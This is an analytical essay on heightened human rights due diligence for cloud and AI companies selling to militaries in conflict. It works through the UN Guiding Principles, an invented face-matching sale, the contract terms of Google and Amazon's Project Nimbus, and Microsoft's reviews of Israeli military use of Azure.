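# Heightened human rights due diligence for AI and cloud contracts with militaries in conflict

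## What heightened due diligence requires of a cloud or AI supplier

Heightened human rights due diligence requires a company that works in or supplies an armed conflict to find out how its business may harm people or worsen the conflict, and to act on what it finds. Much of the UN guidance uses examples from mining, oil and construction. Armed forces now also rent computing (storage, processing power, image recognition and other AI services), often from companies that also serve banks and hospitals. What must such a company check before it sells computing to an army at war, and keep checking while it sells?

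### The UN Guiding Principles

Heightened due diligence starts from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs), 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. They rest on three pillars: states have a duty to protect people from abuse, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and people who suffer harm must have access to remedy. The second pillar matters most for suppliers. Miller, Cechvala and Kaye (2025) explain in *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence*, a training guide for the UN Development Programme (UNDP), that this responsibility applies to every company, whatever its size or sector, and extends to whoever ends up using the product. Obeying local law may not be enough, since a company should meet whichever standard protects people better. Good works do not offset harm, so a provider cannot make up for hosting a harmful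 surveillance system by also hosting a famine relief database free of charge.

Human rights due diligence is how a company puts this responsibility into practice. The company assesses the harm it has done or may do, acts on the findings, tracks whether the action worked, and communicates what it did. Alongside due diligence, it should remedy harm it failed to prevent. Since no company can address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people suffer it) and irremediability (how hard it would be to restore them to their earlier situation). A single wrongful killing is severe despite its narrow scope, because it is extremely grave and cannot be reversed.

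The company's duties then depend on how it is involved. The UNGPs distinguish three kinds of involvement, and Miller and colleagues describe each kind and the minimum duty it carries.

| Involvement | Test | Minimum duty |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The company's own activities are enough to produce the harm | Prevent the harm or, failing that, stop and remedy it |
| Contribute | The company's activities make the harm more likely or more serious, but are not enough to produce it | Prevent or stop its own part, remedy that part, and use leverage on the other contributors |
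| Directly linked | The harm has a link to the company's operations, products or services, but the company has neither caused it nor contributed to it | Use leverage to prevent or reduce the harm and to get others to remedy it |

Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. A cloud provider's leverage can come from the contract, from technical control over the customer's account, or from allies such as other companies and friendly governments. The table also shows that only a company that causes or contributes to harm has to help repair it, so every supplier has a financial reason to describe itself as "directly linked".

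### What conflict adds

The 2011 UNGPs contain no separate procedure for war. In *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions* (2020), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, derived heightened due diligence from the principle of proportionality. The higher the risk, the more thorough the process should be, and the risk of gross abuse rises in conflict. *Business in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Contexts*, by the consultancy and business network BSR, instead describes heightened due diligence as going beyond what the UNGPs require. The difference matters because a company that skips the extra work has failed to meet the UNGPs under the Working Group's reading but has only declined an optional improvement under BSR's. The Working Group's reading is stronger because Principle 17 already ties the complexity of due diligence to the risk of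 severe harm and to the context of the business.

UNDP and the Working Group turned the report into practical advice in *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence for Business in Conflict-Affected Contexts* (2022). The training guide by Miller and colleagues, which UNDP released in November 2025 and corrected in April 2026, builds on that advice.

When does the heightened version apply? The Working Group named four groups of triggers:

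- armed conflict or other serious instability;
- weak or absent state institutions;
- a record of serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law;
- warning signs, such as the stockpiling of arms, emergency laws, hate speech against particular groups, or the expulsion of journalists and aid organisations.

As a rule of thumb, Miller and colleagues recommend carrying out heightened due diligence when it is unclear whether a case requires it. The need is clear when the customer is a defence ministry at war, but harder to judge when a contract was signed in peacetime and war broke out later.

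Heightened due diligence mainly adds a conflict analysis. According to the Working Group, a company should identify the root causes of the tension and the events that could set off violence. It should also map the main actors, their motives and their capacity for violence, and work out how its own operations, products or services affect relations between the groups. Companies have long studied how a war may affect their staff and buildings, but a conflict analysis also requires them to study how their business affects the war. The Working Group says that businesses "are not neutral actors", and some of its examples involve conduct that would pass an ordinary human rights review. Security guards may behave impeccably and still escalate violence by their presence. A lawful hiring policy may look to one community like favouritism towards another.

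A company also has to consult more widely. The Working Group advised companies in volatile places to expand their contact with outsiders, because information is scarce, mistrust is high, and what people believe about a company can matter as much as the facts. It observed that companies in these places are tempted to limit such contact. A company should also plan its exit in advance.

All of this is soft law. No court can fine a company for ignoring the UNGPs themselves, although some legislatures have begun to write parts of them into binding statutes. The standard is the same whether the customer attacked or is defending itself. *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence in Russia and Ukraine*, by the civil society coalition B4Ukraine, applies the same UN guidance to companies with business in those two countries. The coalition also wants companies to declare public support for Ukraine's territorial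 integrity. That is hard to reconcile with the Working Group's advice, given while discussing armed groups, to avoid any activity or statement that others might construe as support for one side. A company that supplies an army has already given up the impartiality this advice is meant to protect.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is a separate and binding body of law. It governs the fighting parties and can also apply to managers and staff whose activities are closely linked to the conflict. The Working Group explained that direct military, logistical or financial support may create such a link far from the battlefield, even if the company never meant to help a party to the fighting. Staff who assist violations risk criminal or civil liability as accomplices. The UNGPs therefore advise companies to treat the risk of involvement in gross abuses as a legal compliance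 issue, so in practice lawyers should examine the sale alongside the human rights team.

### Why computing infrastructure is hard to check

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors, discussed this kind of sale at a closed meeting in 2026. The published summary, *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026), noted that the field had paid more attention to online content than to infrastructure.

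Due diligence is difficult partly because cloud and AI services, unlike missiles, have a wide range of uses. Rented storage may hold payroll files, X-rays or intercepted phone calls, and the invoice may look much the same in each case. Face matching can help an aid agency find civilians who need assistance, or help soldiers decide whom to arrest. A list of forbidden products is therefore of limited use, and the supplier has to ask who the customer is and what the service is for.

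A provider may not get far in its due diligence, because technical and contractual limits restrict what it can see of a customer's use of its services. It can usually see which services an account uses and how much it stores. It often cannot read the contents, because the customer holds the encryption keys or the contract forbids it to look. There is good reason for these limits, since hospitals and newspapers depend on them. GNI's answer is for the company to examine what it can find out before signing, including the customer's human rights record and whether any meaningful safeguard against misuse would remain if the company could not see the end use.

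Governments sometimes buy specialised support along with computing services, and GNI advises more careful diligence about the role of the employees who provide it. An engineer who configures a military system sees more of how it is used than a billing department does, but also takes a more active part in that use.

Secrecy also makes due diligence harder. A ministry may refuse to describe its operations, and the army may be watching the people the provider should consult. In *Conflict-Sensitive Human Rights Due Diligence for ICT Companies*, a toolkit from BSR and JustPeace Labs that Google and Meta helped fund, Easterday (2022) advises companies to be cautious about what they disclose, because a careless report can endanger staff or the people consulted. The civil society experts at GNI's meeting stressed that outsiders who know nothing of a company's diligence can neither identify risks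 nor help reduce them. Both points are sound, but neither source offers a way to reconcile them.

Finally, a provider whose servers and engineers are all outside the war zone is not exempt from heightened due diligence. The UN guidance refers to companies that operate in, or have value chains in, conflict-affected areas, and Miller and colleagues include users in the value chain. Easterday recommends heightened diligence wherever the effects are severe, even if the company has little or no official market there. Distance makes the work harder, though. Easterday would prefer local people to identify the risks, and a remote seller may employ none.

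### An invented sale, step by step

Suppose a defence ministry at war asks a foreign cloud provider for two services, bulk storage and face matching. Face matching software turns a photograph into a set of numbers, compares them with a gallery of known faces, and returns the closest matches with a score for each. The ministry says the purpose is "administration and force protection". Miller and colleagues divide heightened due diligence into eight steps, which the provider decides to follow.

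Step 1 is to understand the conflict. The provider hires outside analysts, who report that the army controls a territory whose residents pass through checkpoints every day. Mass detentions there have set off fighting before, and an armed group recruits among the families of detainees. Detention is therefore a driver of the conflict as well as a human rights problem.

In step 2, the provider connects its products to that analysis and identifies the possible effects on people and on the conflict. Miller and colleagues want the map to identify individual users, so naming only the ministry is too coarse. The provider therefore asks which units will hold accounts, such as the payroll office, the medical corps or the intelligence branch. Easterday adds other questions, including whether the customer's use would comply with humanitarian law and whether the army is likely to use the product for illegal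 targeting.

A supplier can calculate some of the answers. If the checkpoints scan 20,000 people a day and the software wrongly matches one in a thousand of them to a wanted person, soldiers will wrongly stop 20 people a day, or about 7,300 a year. Storage carries a less obvious risk, since cheap space allows an intelligence branch to keep records on everyone instead of only on suspects. The conflict can also affect the provider directly. When GNI met at the start of the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran, there were already reports of damage to data centres.

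Step 3 is to rank these effects, and the guidance on how to do so has changed. In 2020 the Working Group gave priority to issues that were serious for both human rights and the conflict, then to those serious only for the conflict, and last to human rights issues unlikely to feed the conflict. The April 2026 correction to the training guide makes severity decisive and uses those categories only to avoid overlooking something. Suppose the medical corps will store psychiatric records, and a leak would ruin patients' lives without affecting the war. This risk would rank below every significant conflict issue under the 2020 ordering, but it may come first under the corrected text. In the invented case, wrongful detention and death after a false match top the list on either approach.

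Step 4 is to develop a response, which depends on how the provider would be involved if each harm occurred. If a unit the ministry never disclosed misused the storage, the provider would probably be directly linked to the harm. If the provider sold face matching for checkpoints, knowing the error rate and the record of detentions, it could hardly deny contributing to the harm. The provider therefore plans to refuse face matching and to sell storage only to the payroll office and the medical corps. It adds a ban on surveilling civilians to its acceptable use policy, the contract terms that list what a customer may not do. It also reserves the right to inspect account logs and to end the contract if the ministry breaks the terms or international law. Civil society experts recommended such a termination right at GNI's meeting.

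Step 5 is to check the plan with the people it affects and against the conflict analysis, because the plan itself could cause harm. Residents could be endangered by talking to one of the army's suppliers, so the provider consults human rights and humanitarian organisations instead. These organisations point out that the medical corps needs face matching to identify the dead and trace the missing. The provider changes its plan and agrees to sell the tool only for that purpose.

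A sales manager now objects that if the provider refuses the checkpoint work, a less scrupulous rival will take it. In *Tech and conflict*, a guide from the digital rights organisation Access Now, Oribhabor responds that a company relying on this familiar argument should ask whether it can protect people in the new market as well as it does elsewhere. Often it will not be able to give that protection to people living under the control of a hostile army.

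Step 6 is to build the plan into the company's ordinary systems. Plans can easily fail at this step. If the sales team earns a bonus on every extra face search, it will put pressure on the contract's limits. Someone has to approve new accounts, and support engineers need to know which requests to refuse. Miller and colleagues place ultimate responsibility with the chief executives and the board.

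Step 7 is to communicate. Oribhabor expects companies to answer publicly for how they considered human rights, but does not expect them to publish confidential risk assessments. The provider could disclose that it carried out a heightened assessment, which uses it ruled out, and how people can complain.

Step 8 is to repeat all the steps. Easterday recommends reviewing risk ratings quarterly in stable conflicts and at least monthly when the situation calls for it. In the ninth month, a newspaper reports that the intelligence branch has been using the medical corps' account to match the faces of civilians and choose whom to detain. The detail in the report helps the provider investigate. GNI found that claims naming the product, the customer and the harm are easier to investigate than general accusations, and Microsoft's later reviews of its Israeli military contracts began after similarly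 detailed press reports.

### Where "directly linked" becomes "contributing"

On the day of the newspaper report, the provider has a fair case that it is only directly linked to the detentions. It had prohibited the use, and the ministry went ahead without its knowledge. But a few changes to the facts would weaken that case.

Easterday, drawing on the UN human rights office's B-Tech project for technology companies, writes that a company can contribute to harm by facilitating or enabling it, or by giving the user an incentive to cause it. If the provider's engineers had connected the checkpoint cameras, or had lowered the score at which the software reports a match, they would have facilitated or enabled the harm. A steep discount for high volumes of face searches might have given the user such an incentive.

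Suppose instead that the provider reads the report, asks no questions and renews the contract without changing the service. On the B-Tech view, a company's involvement can still change because of what it fails to do, so failing to address a known harm can turn a direct link into a contribution. Easterday warns that this can happen very quickly in a conflict.

The boundary remains disputed because the tests are so broad. Miller and colleagues count a company as contributing if its services make the harm more likely or more consequential. Read literally, this covers almost any useful service to an abusive operation and leaves almost nothing in the "directly linked" category. A provider can fairly object that electricity also makes surveillance easier, and that nobody calls the power company a contributor. It can add that the ministry could have bought its own disks. The second objection holds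 up well for modest amounts of ordinary storage, but it is much weaker if the army came to the provider because its own servers lacked capacity or because few firms could supply the AI service it wanted.

If knowing about a harm increases a company's responsibility, the company has a reason not to look for it. Counting omissions removes some of that incentive, but it is unsettled how hard a provider must look when its contract promises the customer privacy. Easterday treats the three categories as a guide to action and not as an exact determination. That is sensible for a company planning its response, but less useful to a person whom soldiers detained on a false match, because the category decides whether the provider owes that person a remedy or only has to press the ministry to give one.

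The most defensible reading is that a provider of ordinary storage with no sign of abuse is at most directly linked to any harm. A provider that adapts a tool to a harmful use, or that carries on as before after receiving credible and specific evidence of abuse, is contributing to the harm. Reasonable people will disagree about the cases in between.

In either case the provider must now act. It can switch off face matching for the account, demand an explanation, and seek support from its home government. If this fails, it has to consider responsible exit, which means ending the relationship only after assessing and reducing the harm that leaving may do. Miller and colleagues caution that a hasty exit can be as damaging as a late one. Oribhabor adds that much depends on a company's place in the technology "stack", because an infrastructure provider's departure can cut a population off from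 essential and secure communications. This favours a narrow exit here, since leaving the country altogether would hurt hospitals and journalists, whereas closing one ministry's face-matching service would not. The medical corps would still need time to move its patient records.

The archive of faces is the worst problem. If the provider returns it, the intelligence branch can continue with another supplier, but deleting it may destroy evidence of the abuse. The Working Group recommends giving reasonable notice to people affected by an exit, but notice would also give the intelligence branch time to copy everything. A provider is unlikely to settle these questions well during a scandal, and its bargaining power is usually greatest before it signs the contract.

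## Before signing: risk assessment and contract terms in Project Nimbus

The Israeli state rents cloud computing from Google and Amazon under a programme called Project Nimbus. The sale is unusually well documented because parts of Google's internal risk assessment and many of the contract terms have leaked.

Planning for Project Nimbus began in 2019, according to the Government of Israel, which lists the Israel Ministry of Defense (IMOD) and the army among the bodies involved. In April 2021 Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, beat Microsoft, Oracle and IBM to win the tender, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021). The government announced the signed deal in May. The deal has a reported value of $1.2 billion and an initial term of seven years.

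The customers include the Israel Ministry of Defense (IMOD), the army, the Israel Security Agency (Shin Bet, the domestic security service), local authorities and some health care providers. Biddle (2024) reported in *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services* that Israel also requires its leading arms makers to buy from the two companies. Google supplies storage, processing power, data analysis, video calls, and AI tools that detect objects in images and video.

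Google says publicly that ministries run their work on its ordinary commercial cloud and agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that Nimbus "is not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. This describes the contract's purpose without establishing how customers use the service. Amazon has mostly declined to discuss the subject, though it told Data Center Dynamics that it wants its technology to benefit all customers "wherever they are located". In July 2024, Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's central computing unit, told a conference that the army was using civilian companies' cloud storage and AI in the Gaza war. Her slides carried the AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure logos, according to reporting collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2024).

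### Google's assessment in January 2021

Google studied the Project Nimbus deal three months before it won the tender. In December 2024, The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* described the documents that Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants had prepared for executives. In May 2025, The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* added more passages from them and a second internal report, which Google drafted after winning.

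The staff warned that Google's cloud services might help customers violate human rights, for example in the West Bank, and that this could damage the company's reputation. They expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software. They also warned that the contract might force Google to defy foreign courts. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to accept these risks personally before the company submitted its bid.

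Google also hired BSR, the consultancy whose guidance on conflict zones came up earlier, to vet the deal. Its three main recommendations fared badly.

| BSR's advice | What happened, as reported |
|---|---|
| Withhold AI and machine learning from the military and other sensitive customers | Google had done this in other countries but did not do it in Israel |
| Carry out due diligence to check that customers use the services as intended | Google expected to see very little of that use |
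| Write Google's AI principles, which then ruled out weapons and surveillance, into the contract | Israel did not add them |

Google's own staff recommended obtaining "additional assurances" against abuse if the company went ahead. The Intercept could not establish whether Israel ever gave any.

The assessment did a fair part of step 2 of the eight steps in the UN training guide, since it named the riskiest customers and the harm they might do. The published passages contain no conflict analysis and mention no consultation with Palestinians. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked Google about such consultation in a public letter, *Transparency in Due Diligence and Risk Assessment for Project Nimbus* (2024). EFF also asked whether confidentiality kept Google itself from knowing which agencies had access.

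Google expected the contract to bring in $1.26 billion over seven years, including $525 million from the defence ministry (IMOD) and $208 million from the rest of central government. The ministry would supply about 42 per cent of the revenue from a contract that Google describes as not directed at sensitive military work. That share is compatible with Google's description, because an army also has routine work such as payroll and warehousing, and, according to the internal reports, classified work falls under a separate contract code-named "Natrolite". Google did not answer The Intercept's question about its part in that contract. A larger estimate of $3.3 billion, for 2023 to 2027, covered everything Google might sell from a new Israeli data centre, including sales to banks and drug companies.

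The documents prove that Google's staff foresaw abuse and expected to have little visibility into it, but not that anyone used Google's services for a particular abuse. The Intercept went further when it wrote that Google knew it "couldn't control" the customer, a reasonable inference from the passages on visibility and restrictions. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a specialist in the laws of war at Harvard, told The Intercept that the wording suggests at least an awareness that violations were likely. If a court agreed, the assessment would become evidence against the company that commissioned it. A company with cautious lawyers might therefore decide it is safer to write less down, which would weaken due diligence.

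### Limits on restricting or suspending service

A supplier that cannot monitor how a customer uses its services can still reserve the right to stop providing them. Under the reported terms of the Nimbus contract, Google and Amazon gave up most of that right.

*Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), an extract from their Guardian investigation, draws on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry papers. Abraham's version for +972 Magazine, republished by The Wire, adds that the leak included the finalised contract. According to these papers, Israel may use any service that Israeli law permits, provided it does not infringe copyright or resell the technology. It may also put any data in the cloud. The companies may not restrict or withdraw access, even if Israel breaches their terms of service. If they did, they would face financial penalties and a lawsuit. According to Google's second internal report,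 Israel can extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

Documents seen by The New York Times record that the Israeli government accepted Google's right to suspend customers who violated its terms of service or acceptable use policy. This conflicts with the ban on suspension, and no published account reconciles the two. More evidence supports the ban. In 2021 Zviel Ganz, a Finance Ministry lawyer, told reporters that the tender did not allow the companies to shut off service, as Data Center Dynamics reported. The Intercept (2024) found a contract document under which only a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" applies, and the ministry keeps those terms confidential. Google's second report also noted that any conflict between its terms and the government's requirements would be settled in the customer's favour. Google may therefore have a formal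 right to suspend that it could not use in practice.

These terms weaken step 4, responding to harm a company has identified, and make responsible exit very expensive. The supplier can still complain, but the customer knows the supplier cannot follow up with action. Microsoft, which serves the Israeli military under separate contracts, was able to withdraw some services in September 2025.

Israel understandably wanted the ban, because a state that moves its ministries onto foreign companies' servers cannot let those companies cut off service whenever employees or shareholders object. That argument is strong for tax offices and clinics, but it does not explain why the same guarantee has to cover an intelligence unit's AI tools. A contract could treat the two differently.

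Google declined to tell the Guardian which demands it had accepted. It repeated that it had been "very clear" about the contract and the policies governing it, and called the report another attempt to falsely imply otherwise. Amazon replied that it respects customers' privacy and does not discuss customers without their consent. The Finance Ministry confirmed that "stringent contractual obligations" bind both companies but would not disclose them.

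### The security-cleared team

Google's internal reports also describe a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances. The team would train with the security agencies, take part in joint drills and receive information from the state that it could not share with the rest of Google. Google staff wrote that Google Cloud did not offer this arrangement to any other country.

The published passages do not show that the team helps with military operations. Its drills concern "specific threats", and a government may reasonably want to warn its provider about an attack on a data centre without telling the whole company. But the arrangement is a problem for step 6, which builds human rights checks into the company's ordinary systems, because the employees closest to the security agencies may be unable to report misuse they notice to the human rights staff or the executives who answer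 for the contract. Google could then know of an abuse, through its employees, without the information reaching its decision-makers. A workable contract would at least let cleared staff report suspected violations to a cleared executive. Google did not answer The Intercept's detailed questions and instead sent a statement it had used the year before.

### Signalling foreign demands for data

A foreign court or prosecutor can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. According to the Finance Ministry papers, Israel wanted to be warned of such orders anyway, and Google and Amazon agreed to an unusual contract term under which they would warn it through small payments.

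The size of the payment would identify the country by its telephone code. If an American authority obtained Israeli data under a gag order, the company would pay Israel 1,000 shekels, because the American code is 1. For Italy, whose code is 39, it would pay 3,900. The company would have to pay within 24 hours of handing over the data. If it judged that the gag order ruled out even this hint, it would pay 100,000 shekels, revealing that a country had the data but not which one. Israeli officials acknowledged that their demands "might collide" with American law.

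The coded payments would obstruct remedy and the legal compliance that the UNGPs expect where gross abuse is possible. If a prosecutor investigated whether soldiers had used a cloud service in a war crime, a coded payment would reveal to the suspects' government that the investigation existed and which country was running it. Google's January 2021 assessment supports part of the account, since staff recorded duties to notify Israel of foreign legal scrutiny and to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" requests for access, but only the Israeli papers mention the coded payments.

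Both companies deny breaking the law. Google said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations in the United States or anywhere else was "categorically wrong". Amazon said it has no processes to get around its confidentiality duties under binding orders. The Finance Ministry said it was baseless to suggest that it makes companies break the law. In these statements, none of the three denied that the clause exists, and neither company told the Guardian whether it had ever sent such a payment. The companies may have accepted a clause they never meant to follow.

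### The Rekognition report

On 16 November 2026 Davies and Abraham reported in the Guardian that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an AWS data centre near Tel Aviv. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, they cited leaked documents and military sources. The army department responsible, known as Rolling Stone, reportedly told Amazon in early 2024 that it was uploading the pictures so it could use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, for a facial recognition project. The department's database holds identity photographs, family ties, work permits and checkpoint crossings for millions of people, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Guardian* (2026).

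The reporters could not establish whether the 3.5 million pictures included those that soldiers took at Gaza checkpoints. ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026) pointed out that the Guardian did not reproduce the documents. BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a very short summary that credits Haaretz, reports that it is unclear whether the system ever became operational. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* and NEWSru.co.il both place the army's wider transfer of data to AWS under Nimbus, but neither says specifically that the photographs were uploaded under it.

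The sharpest criticism came from HonestReporting, a group that monitors the media for bias against Israel. In *What the Guardian Didn't Explain About Amazon's Facial Recognition Tool*, Truzman (2026) objected that the article never established whether soldiers treated a match as a lead to check or as grounds for detention. He noted that the Guardian reported that Israel used Rekognition to identify hostages, but did not make clear whether the "facial recognition technology" the army used to identify suspects included Rekognition. The wrongful identifications the Guardian cited involved software from another company, Corsight. He also pointed out that both reporters worked on *NAZA*, a Guardian-produced film about the killing of Palestinian civilians. These are fair points about what the evidence can support, but they do not challenge the reported upload.

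Checking the results matters because Amazon itself warns that even a similarity score of 99 per cent does not guarantee a match. For public safety uses, it recommends a threshold of at least 99 per cent and human review. Searching more photographs makes errors more likely. At a hypothetical rate of one false match per million comparisons, searching for one person among 3.5 million photographs would produce about 3.5 false matches on average.

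The army declined to comment on services related to its operational needs. AWS replied that it has no "visibility" into the workloads customers run in its cloud. It also rejected a claim that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices, describing the visits as routine customer meetings.

### Does a lack of visibility excuse the supplier?

There is a serious argument that AWS is right not to inspect its customers' files, and that the army is responsible for how it uses the technology. EFF, which has pressed the companies hard over Israel, has long maintained that the misuse of a general-purpose technology should not by itself be enough to blame the supplier. A cloud company that could inspect a ministry's files could also inspect a newspaper's, and governments would soon order it to.

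Others argue that a supplier should settle the problem before it signs. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who reviewed parts of Google's assessment, said in the Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* that accepting a contract which prevents periodic checks "flies against the whole idea of due diligence". Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights told The Intercept that a company must react as the risk of misuse grows, and that ignorance combined with inaction increases its exposure to liability. That risk grew after Nimbus was signed, when war began in October 2023.

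For ordinary storage, the first view is persuasive until someone produces credible evidence of abuse. It is weak for face recognition sold to an army that controls a civilian population, because much of the necessary diligence requires no access to the customer's data. BSR's advice to withhold AI from the military would have worked without any monitoring. A provider can also ask which units will hold accounts, and reserve the right to switch off a single service, without monitoring anything. And if the army did tell Amazon what it wanted Rekognition for, Amazon knew the purpose without seeing any photographs, a point its published reply about visibility does not address.

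The practical objection is that Google and Amazon had little room to bargain. A Google lawyer had warned in an email that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract" on terms favourable to the government. Google and Amazon beat Microsoft, reportedly in part because they were willing to accept the controls. A supplier generally has the most leverage before signing, but in a tender like this one it may be able to do little more than decline to bid, and if only one company declines, the contract may just go to another.

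That choice still counts under the UNGPs, and nothing in them guarantees that a company can make every sale acceptable. Google's staff had foreseen severe harm, and also that the company could not monitor for it or easily stop it. Declining would have meant giving up an expected $180 million a year, about 0.07 per cent of Google's 2021 sales, and a foothold in a market where Google was trying to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft.

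## After signing: Microsoft's two reviews of Israeli military use of Azure

Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender but kept selling to the Israeli military under separate contracts with its ordinary terms of service. It could therefore still cut off a customer that broke those terms, a right that Google and Amazon had largely given up. In 2025 it twice reviewed the military's use of Azure, its cloud platform. The first review found nothing wrong, but four months later the second led Microsoft to withdraw services.

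### The first review

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press (AP) investigation published in February, used internal company data to measure the growth of this business. In March 2024 the Israeli military used Microsoft and OpenAI models nearly 200 times as much as it had just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data it kept on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (13.6 million gigabytes) by July 2024. The nearly 200-fold increase is hard to interpret because the reporters gave no starting level, but the amount of stored data is very large.

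An Israeli intelligence officer told AP that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance. Analysts could then check the results against the army's own targeting systems. One officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by machine mistranslations of Arabic, though AP did not link those mistakes to a Microsoft product. The military replied that AI helped it find targets faster without reducing accuracy, and that analysts examined each target independently.

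Microsoft (2025) published the result of its first review on 15 May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry (IMOD) had broken the terms of service.

Microsoft disclosed in the same statement that its review had two large gaps. It did not cover how customers use Microsoft software on their own servers, or IMOD's government cloud, which other companies supply, because Microsoft can see neither. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, reported that Microsoft did not name the outside firm, publish its report or say whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown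 University still thought the statement remarkable, because a company was dictating terms of use to a government at war. She compared it to a tank manufacturer telling a country what it may use the tanks for.

The reviewers were also unlikely to find what they were looking for. If an analyst uses Azure to translate a call, checks the translation against a separate targeting system and passes a name to an air force planner, the harm occurs several steps away from anything a Microsoft employee would know about. Under the UNGPs, a company should also ask whether its service made the harm more likely. Microsoft's statement did not address this.

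### Unit 8200's phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published an investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure. Azure let the unit keep the calls of almost everyone, whereas its own servers had room only for those of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects.

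By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said soldiers searched it for an excuse to arrest someone when they lacked a good enough reason. Several sources also said the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

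The leaked documents also described Microsoft's role. In late 2021 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. Microsoft engineers then worked in daily contact with the unit on a customised, segregated area of Azure. The unit told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70 per cent of its data there, including secret and top secret material. Microsoft expected hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue over five years.

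Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended for only ten minutes and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians. One intelligence source found it hard to believe that the executives in Israel didn't know, since they had heard that the unit's servers were full and that the files were audio. The army's spokesperson went further than Microsoft, saying the company had never worked with the army on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold IMOD cloud services.

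The customer had foreseen the human rights problem. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on corporate due diligence could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. The documents summarising the 2021 meeting at Microsoft did not mention Palestinians.

### The second review and the suspension

Nine days after the Guardian's article appeared, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, supported by a technical consultancy, to review the allegations. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. The evidence included the Israel Ministry of Defense's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions, including cloud storage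 and AI services, belonging to one unit of the ministry.

Smith did not name the unit, which the press identified as Unit 8200, or confirm that it had stored intercepted calls or used them to choose targets. His wording was more cautious than that of AP's report, which SecurityWeek carried as *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. According to that report, the review had determined that Microsoft's products helped carry out mass surveillance.

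Most of the relationship continued. Microsoft kept protecting Israel's networks against cyberattacks, and the military kept hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not tell AP how it would stop the military from moving the same work to one of those subscriptions. Hossam Nasr, a former employee who campaigns against the contracts, called the decision an unprecedented win but complained that it affected a small subset of services to a single unit.

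Nasr's description is accurate, but a narrow suspension is defensible. It targets the reported abuse and leaves services that protect civilians in place, as a responsible exit normally should. Its weakness is that Microsoft has given outsiders no way to check whether the abuse was limited to that one unit.

### What business records can establish

Microsoft closed the matter on 4 June 2026 by releasing its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). Covington had finished its work, and its factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft, Covington and the consultants had not opened any IMOD content. They had worked from Microsoft's business data, which Smith had earlier described as including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

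An investigator can use billing records to identify which accounts bought storage, how much, in which country and alongside which AI services, and emails to establish what the customer asked for and what the engineers understood. If a unit's storage grows by thousands of terabytes while its spending on speech transcription climbs, and an engineer mentions audio files in a message, the investigator could reasonably conclude, without hearing any audio, that the unit was transcribing recordings in bulk.

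The investigator could not tell whose voices were on the recordings, or whether an officer used one of them to pick a target. The method can therefore produce good grounds for suspending a service, but it can never show that the customer did no harm. This undermines the May 2025 finding of "no evidence" of harm, because one would expect to find none in such records whether or not harm occurred. Microsoft's 2026 summary neither repeats nor withdraws that finding.

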